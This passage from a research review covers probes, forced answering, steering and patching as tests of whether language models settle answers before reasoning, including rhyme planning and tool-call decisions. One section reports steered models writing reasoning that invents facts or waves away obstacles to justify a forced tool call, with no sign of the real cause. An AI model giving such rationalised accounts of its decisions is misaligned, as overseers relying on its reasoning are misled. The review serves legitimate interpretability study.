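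Linear probes predicted δ from hidden states with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 on new runs of the same parity task. On a reworded prompt that was not in their training data, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The hidden states still contained the information, since probes trained on several wordings did well on all of them, but the direction that encoded it varied with the wording.

Steering barely changed the answers. The most effective vector moved δ by 0.115 on average, but δ was typically 2.58 away from the point where the preference would switch. The vector switched the favoured answer in 1.6% of cases and changed none of the verdicts in a small set of generated outputs. Zhang and colleagues also steered individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Steering the heads that best predicted δ had no more effect than steering randomly chosen ones, so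 a component can predict the preference very well and still contribute little to it.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Most studies of longer reasoning force the model to answer after each step by adding a phrase such as "the final answer is". *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls the resulting list of answers an answer trajectory, which begins with the answer the model gives without any reasoning.

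Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied this to three reasoning models on maths, logic and science problems. After each sentence, they recorded the model's confidence p_i, based on the probability of the first token of its forced answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary:

i* = the sentence i with the largest p_i − p_{i−1}

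Every chain of thought has a largest rise, so a boundary always exists by this definition. But the rise does seem to be sharp, since for gpt-oss-20b it was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the boundary, the model sometimes gave a confident answer that it later dropped. On the MATH problems, runs with such a guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the rest.

The boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for Gemma-4-26B, depending on the dataset, and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't tell from them whether the answer is still changing.

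These positions describe only some questions, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every run in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This filter suits a study of reasoning that helps, but it removes the clearest cases of early answers. It also weakens their claim that a boundary's position depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, because it removes many of the easy questions, which would have shown the strongest effect of difficulty.

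They also excluded runs where an intermediate answer began with the same token as the final one. This ruled out 57% of Gemma's runs on the AIME competition problems.

In a further test, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they cut the text at the boundary and changed some of the numbers before it. In the other, they kept the whole text and changed only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

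| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

At the higher setting, changing the text after the boundary altered the answer in 28% of runs, so that text has some influence, although Scalena and colleagues conclude that it has "little to no impact" on the answer.

The comparison is also unequal. When the changes came after the boundary, the model still had all the earlier reasoning, perhaps including a clear statement of the answer, but it had no later text that might have corrected the damage when they came before it. The 95% may partly reflect the tendency Garcia found to copy a stated answer. A fairer test would change the numbers before the boundary while keeping the original text after it.

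Finding the boundary by forced answering takes an extra run for every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to detect it from hidden states. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the reasoning tokens but lowered accuracy from 80% to about 71%, or 89% of the original. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the original accuracy. The probes' training labels came from forced answering, so the probes learn any errors that method makes.

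### Where the methods disagree

Suppose a model counts the ones in a random string of digits, writes down every step, and gets the parity right 99% of the time. If we rerun it from the prompt, 99% of runs end in the right answer, so the outcome is settled before the first token. If we instead force an answer at that point, the answer will be right about half the time, as Qwen3-32B's answers were without reasoning. Forced answering would place the commitment near the last digit.

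Neither result is a mistake. Rerunning the model measures whether the run could still end differently, and forced answering measures whether the model can already give its answer. On parity, the model reliably reaches the answer, but only by writing out the steps. The coin task in *Forking Paths* is a small version of this, since the answer depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and there the outcome was settled from the start. (With only two people in its examples, though, GPT-3.5 might have managed those without reasoning.)

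A forced answer's probability also doesn't behave like the fair forecast described earlier, whose changes can't be predicted. On parity, the probability of the right answer predictably rises from about 0.5 to nearly 1 in almost every run. If it rises in one jump, the squared change is about 0.25, but the true outcome distribution had only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, of uncertainty left to resolve. The rise shows when the calculation is finished but gives almost no information about when the outcome became likely.

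The methods can also disagree in the other direction, since a model could give the same forced answer at every step even though 40% of its full runs end in something else. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss this, because they record only the most likely answer at each cut, and probability could move between answers without changing which one is most likely. A forced answer can also have a high probability and still differ from how the run usually ends. Qwen3-8B's answer was almost always to speak when it was forced to answer without reasoning, but usually to stay silent after it had reasoned.

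*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the two measures using a model that answers questions about future events. The forced answer matched the most common answer from full runs on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% in two later sets. The paper takes this to mean that for two-thirds of questions, the model would have committed to the same answer immediately. But a match only shows that the two methods have the same leading answer, which might appear in 95% of full runs or in 40%. Reasoning made the leading answer more probable on about two-thirds of questions, which suggests that many outcomes were not yet settled when the forced answer matched.

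Forcing an answer also changes the run being measured. Scalena and colleagues point out that the added phrase pushes the model to commit when it might have continued to reason. The model may rarely have seen text cut off this way in training, so a wrong answer can reflect the interruption as much as the state of the reasoning. The model also keeps computing after the cut. Boppana and colleagues note that it can draw on the hidden states of all the earlier text and gets a few more forward passes before it answers. A correct forced answer may therefore depend on computation that the original run had not yet done at that point.

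## Whether the predictive signal causes the outcome

A probe can forecast an outcome correctly from information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers steer the model by changing a hidden state, then check whether the output changes as predicted. Results so far are mixed. Merzouk and colleagues made solutions longer or shorter by steering along a length probe's weights. In the parity experiments, steering barely changed the model's preference for "yes" or "no", although probes had predicted that preference with correlations above 0.9.

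### Why early states predict later tokens

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why a hidden state should contain information about later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes some information because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. Under breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to help predict later ones. For example, detecting that a text is a recipe helps predict the next word and most of the words after it.

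Under both explanations, later tokens can use the information through attention. The explanations differ only on why the model learned to compute it.

Pre-caching is possible because training minimises the sum of the prediction errors at all positions. The error at one position depends partly on earlier hidden states, so training also adjusts the earlier computation to reduce later errors. Wu and colleagues removed this influence with myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier states, but training adjusts the computation at each position only to improve the prediction made there. The myopia gap is the resulting loss in performance:

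myopia gap = loss with myopic training − loss with ordinary training

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task on which pre-caching should help. Each position n has a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The model has to output

y_n = z_n Σ_i sin(10 x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n) x_n

where i runs from 1 to 10. When the switch is off, the model only has to copy x_n. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which are hard for a two-layer model to compute all at once. It is easier for each position to compute its own sine in the first layer, so that a later position can add up the stored values.

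The ordinary model appears to have learned this method. After the first layer, a linear probe could read sin(10 x_n) at position n, where the value is not needed. With p at 0.01, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10, while always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. At that setting, there is only a 10% chance that the stored value will be used at any of the next ten positions, so a model can learn to prepare information that it will probably never use.

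On ordinary text, Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. But pre-caching increased with model size and was no longer negligible in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Most models in the forecasting studies are larger still. A small myopia gap also doesn't rule out pre-caching in a particular model, because it shows only that a model could do nearly as well without it.

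*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds another explanation, called circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature because some positions require it, it may compute that feature at others too.

Rofin and colleagues tested this on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Linear probes can still recover what is on these squares, but less accurately than for the squares that matter. The researchers split each training update into the parts due to the next move, to later moves (pre-caching) and to shared parameters (circuit sharing), and measured how much each part contributed to the model's representation of the irrelevant squares. The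 95% intervals were 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing, 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching and −4.7 to 2.7 for the next move. Circuit sharing therefore seems to have contributed the most.

Rofin and colleagues also applied their method to a pretrained language model. The features with unusually high or low influence on later tokens tended to involve formal material such as code. This result doesn't show how much of a language model's information about later tokens comes from pre-caching. But the Othello result shows that a probe can read information at a position where the model has no immediate use for it.

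### What steering and patching can show

In steering, researchers multiply the chosen vector by a number called the strength and add the result to the hidden states. In activation patching, they replace the whole state with one from another run, as in Pal and colleagues' transplants. With both methods, they check whether the output changes in the predicted direction and whether an unrelated vector or state has the same effect. If only the chosen intervention works, the information in that state can influence the output.

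Showing that the information normally influences the output is harder. A large vector can push the state outside the range that the model produces on its own. The model may also normally rely on another copy of the information and respond to this one only when someone changes it. Removing the information from an ordinary run and checking whether the output gets worse is more informative, although a second copy can hide the effect.

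### Steering the decision to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues added a vector equal to the average hidden state before tool calls minus the average hidden state before other replies. At a strength of 1, this would move the average state before other replies exactly onto the average state before tool calls. They used strengths of 4, 8 and 12 in most settings, but 10, 20 and 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the hidden states were much larger.

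The table shows how often steering reversed the decision when the model reasoned first, with 100 held-out requests for each direction.

| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented, weakest | Calls prevented, strongest | Calls induced, weakest | Calls induced, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10% | 49% | 16% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6% | 26% | 11% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10% | 11% | 3% | 21% |
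| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9% | 58% | 29% | 79% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, stronger steering reversed more decisions. The exception was preventing GLM's tool calls on When2Call, where the rate stayed near 10% at every strength.

The control vectors from a true-or-false task came from hidden states of similar size but reversed no decisions. Neither general disruption nor random variation between runs can therefore explain the reversals. But the control doesn't identify what the tool-call vector represents. The two averages differ in everything that tends to separate the two groups of prompts, including whether a suitable tool is available. Adding the vector may make the model mistake an unsuitable tool for a suitable one, and its decision would then follow from that mistake. The steered "baby Shark" run fits this explanation, because the model treats the volume function as a way to play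 the song in its reasoning.

The steering strengths also weaken the claim that this signal normally determines the decision. If the difference between the two averages were enough to determine whether the model calls a tool, steering at a strength of about 1 should reverse many decisions, but even a strength of 4 reversed only 3% to 16%. The vector may capture only part of what drives the decision, or the rest of the model may largely counteract its effect.

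Reasoning also made the decisions easier to reverse. At the highest strength, steering reversed 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning off and 26% to 62% with it on. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector at every token, so a model that reasons for hundreds of tokens receives it hundreds of times. Much of the effect probably comes from changing the reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pre-generation state has already fixed the decision and the reasoning only justifies it.

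Some decisions were probably less certain than others. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the requests whose outcome changed under steering had longer unsteered reasoning on average than those whose outcome did not, although one of the gaps was only seven tokens. For instance, when the researchers induced tool calls from Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens for the decisions they reversed and 158 for the rest. If longer reasoning indicates a less certain decision, this agrees with Zur and colleagues' finding that steering works better before the outcome is settled.

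### Reasoning that justifies the change

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare each steered response with the original and choose among six descriptions, such as "confabulated support" for invented facts, default values and user intentions. The judges agreed on the description for 161 of the tool calls that steering had induced. In 156 of these, the reasoning contained either invented support for the call or an obstacle that was mentioned and dismissed on weak grounds.

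When steering prevented a tool call, the reasoning more often became hesitant. In one example, a user wants a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and Qwen3-4B normally searches for one. With steering, the model keeps considering whether the search needs a state as well as a city. Its reasoning becomes almost three times as long as the original, and it finally asks for more details.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning is often a rationalisation of a change forced by steering. The text gives no hint that steering was the cause. However, the model had originally decided against a tool call for these requests, often because information was missing or no tool fitted, so it could hardly argue for a call without inventing something or dismissing an obstacle.

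The order of events is also unclear. Because the vector acts throughout the reasoning, it may first distort the argument, and the distorted argument may then lead to the tool call. Adding the vector only to the pre-generation state in one test, and only during the reasoning in another, would help show which has more effect.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence that a language model plans ahead comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), part of the hidden state at the line break, before the second line began, represented "rabbit". When the Anthropic researchers suppressed that part, the model chose other rhymes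 such as "habit" much more often, and the earlier words in the line changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end in "green" by inserting a representation of that word, although it neither rhymed nor fitted the context.

The suppression test is good evidence that the model normally uses the signal, because it removes something the model had computed on its own. But the study covers only a few examples in one model, and outside researchers can't repeat it because the model is closed. Three later studies looked for similar planning in open models.

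Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and generated 105 opening lines for each. To steer from one family to another, they took the difference between the families' average states, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single token. This intervention is much gentler than the one used for tool calls.

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. But this is weak evidence of planning, because a model could write most of the second line without a plan and then choose the rhyme by attending to the last word of the first line, where steering had altered the sound.

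The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. If changing the hidden state there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

### Readable at the line break but unused

*Where's the Plan?* compares probes with patching in three model families. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the rhyme clearly better from the line break than from the first token of the second line. This advantage grew with model size, and in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama 3 models it was too small to distinguish from zero.

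The patching experiment used pairs of opening lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". It copied the hidden states at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. In one successful case, the model followed "She felt a sudden sense of fright" with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme when the experiment replaced the states at every layer.

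| Model | States replaced at the last word | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing the last word's state with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence, almost never produced the new rhyme. In the large Qwen and Llama models, information about the rhyme can therefore be read at the line break, but changing it has almost no effect on which rhyme the models produce. They seem to rely on the last word itself throughout the second line.

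The study used only five pairs of lines, so the exact rates are uncertain. For the best single layer in Gemma-3-27B, the rate at the line break was 63% (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The difference from the other models is still far too large for the small sample to explain.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word works in the early layers and loses most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Five attention heads appear to carry the signal from the last word to the line break. To test them, the study changed only the last word's state and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. It then inserted only those outputs into an ordinary run. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, nearly as often as replacing the entire state at the best layer. Random sets of heads never produced it.

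These results identify a route that the model probably uses without any intervention, but they don't prove that it does. *Where's the Plan?* acknowledges that the information at the line break might matter only when someone inserts it. A more direct test would be to switch off the five heads in ordinary runs and check whether the model rhymes less often.

The steering and patching results agree for the models that both studies tested. Size alone can't explain which models use the line break, since the effect appears in Gemma 2 9B but not in the larger Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-70B.

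### Does the rhyme shape the words before it?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans only if it meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it. A successful probe doesn't show that either condition holds. In their example, a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and a probe could predict many later numbers even though the task needs no planning.

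Hanna and Ameisen found both kinds of planning over a very short distance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant", so the choice of "an" depends on a word the model has not written yet. They used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into features with recognisable meanings. In Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" were active before the model chose the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely, but multiplying random features did not. The effects were close to zero when the correct article was "a", probably because models tend to choose the more common article anyway.

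In couplets, by contrast, Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models do little planning when they start the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. The researchers then weakened the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and strengthened those of another rhyme. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming, so they did some forward planning.

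To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and the original second lines, then had the model complete each line while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often for both, so the steered lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion, in tests that also included Qwen3 models. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the second line's final word, and let the model complete the line. In every model, the ending came from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Steering could also change the middle of a line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered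 towards "-ight".

Both tests have weaknesses that could explain part of the disagreement. Rhyming words can share a subject, as "night", "light" and "bright" do. A second line could therefore favour the right rhyme family just by staying on the subject of the first, and a vector averaged over many "-ight" lines could encode that subject as well as the sound. Hanna and Ameisen's test could miss some planning because their automatic search found only some of the rhyme features, and the test left the others unchanged.

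In both studies, larger models did better. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few couplets in which Qwen3-14B had a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". This kind of planning covers a short phrase rather than the whole line.

### Recovering answers from failed reasoning

Patching can also test whether hidden states contain information that the model's reasoning doesn't use. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems step by step, and saved the hidden states from every token of the reasoning. Then they gave the model the same problem, told it to answer directly, replaced the hidden state at the last prompt token with one of the saved states, and let the model continue.

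Without patching, Llama got 8.7% of the problems right when answering directly and 84.6% with reasoning. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen. Llama's own reasoning had failed on about 200 problems, and patches recovered the answer to all but six of them.

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a single state can contain enough information to solve a problem even when the reasoning it came from ends in a wrong answer. This suggests that a state can hold an answer that the run never gives, but a patch can also succeed when the state doesn't contain the answer, because the model can write up to 400 more tokens afterwards and may solve the problem in them.

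Most successful patches seem to work by making Llama write out a full solution. When a patch did this, the answer was right 62.5% of the time. When Llama gave only a final answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely better than without patching. The saved states come from runs in which Llama solved the problem step by step, so a patch may mainly make it do so again.

The position of the best states supports this explanation. When the model could write enough tokens, a single combination of position and layer from the first quarter of the reasoning recovered 71% to 80% of the problems, while the best combination from any later quarter recovered at most 24%. At the point where the early states occur, the model still had most of the calculation to do. Late states worked best when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, so they are more likely to contain an answer. But recovering many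 problems this way required trying at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

The 99.5% also depends on the size of the search. A solution of 180 tokens gives nearly 3,000 combinations of token and layer, and a problem counts as recovered if any one of them works. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% still led to the right answer. A fair comparison for the 99.5% would be the share of problems recovered by at least one of 3,000 random vectors.

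Patched states from runs that ended incorrectly can still lead to the right answer, but patches from correct runs work more often. For a randomly chosen correct run and incorrect run, there is an 82% chance that the correct run has the larger share of successful patches.

### Directions that depend on the answer key

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends this work to 25 tasks. For each question, it divides the reasoning states into those that gave the right answer when patched in and those that did not. It then subtracts half the average of the unsuccessful states from the average of the successful ones, and turns the last state of the direct-answer prompt to point in this direction without changing its magnitude.

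With steering, mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. With ordinary reasoning, it was 69% for Llama and 77% for Qwen. The steered models wrote 19 tokens on average, about a tenth as many as with ordinary reasoning.

These scores don't show that the models had worked out the answers, because building each direction required the answer key. If the right answer to a question is "true", a patch counts as successful when it makes the model output "true" and unsuccessful when it makes the model output "false". The difference between the two groups could then push the model towards "true" whether or not it had worked out the answer. Steering towards the average unsuccessful state lowered accuracy to 9% for Llama and 16% for Qwen. Most of the tasks have a fixed set of options, so this is worse than guessing, as we would expect if the directions represent particular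 answers.

The arithmetic tasks are harder to explain this way, since the model has to produce a number and writes out some of the work. On GSM8K, Llama roughly matched its usual accuracy with reasoning while writing an average of 39 tokens instead of 179. It seems to have needed much less text than it normally writes, although the answer key still determined which states went into each direction.

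The gains disappeared without a separate direction for each question. A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46% for Llama and lowered it from 52% to 50% for Qwen, even though the average included those same questions. Using a regression to predict each question's direction from the direct-answer prompt did not raise accuracy either.
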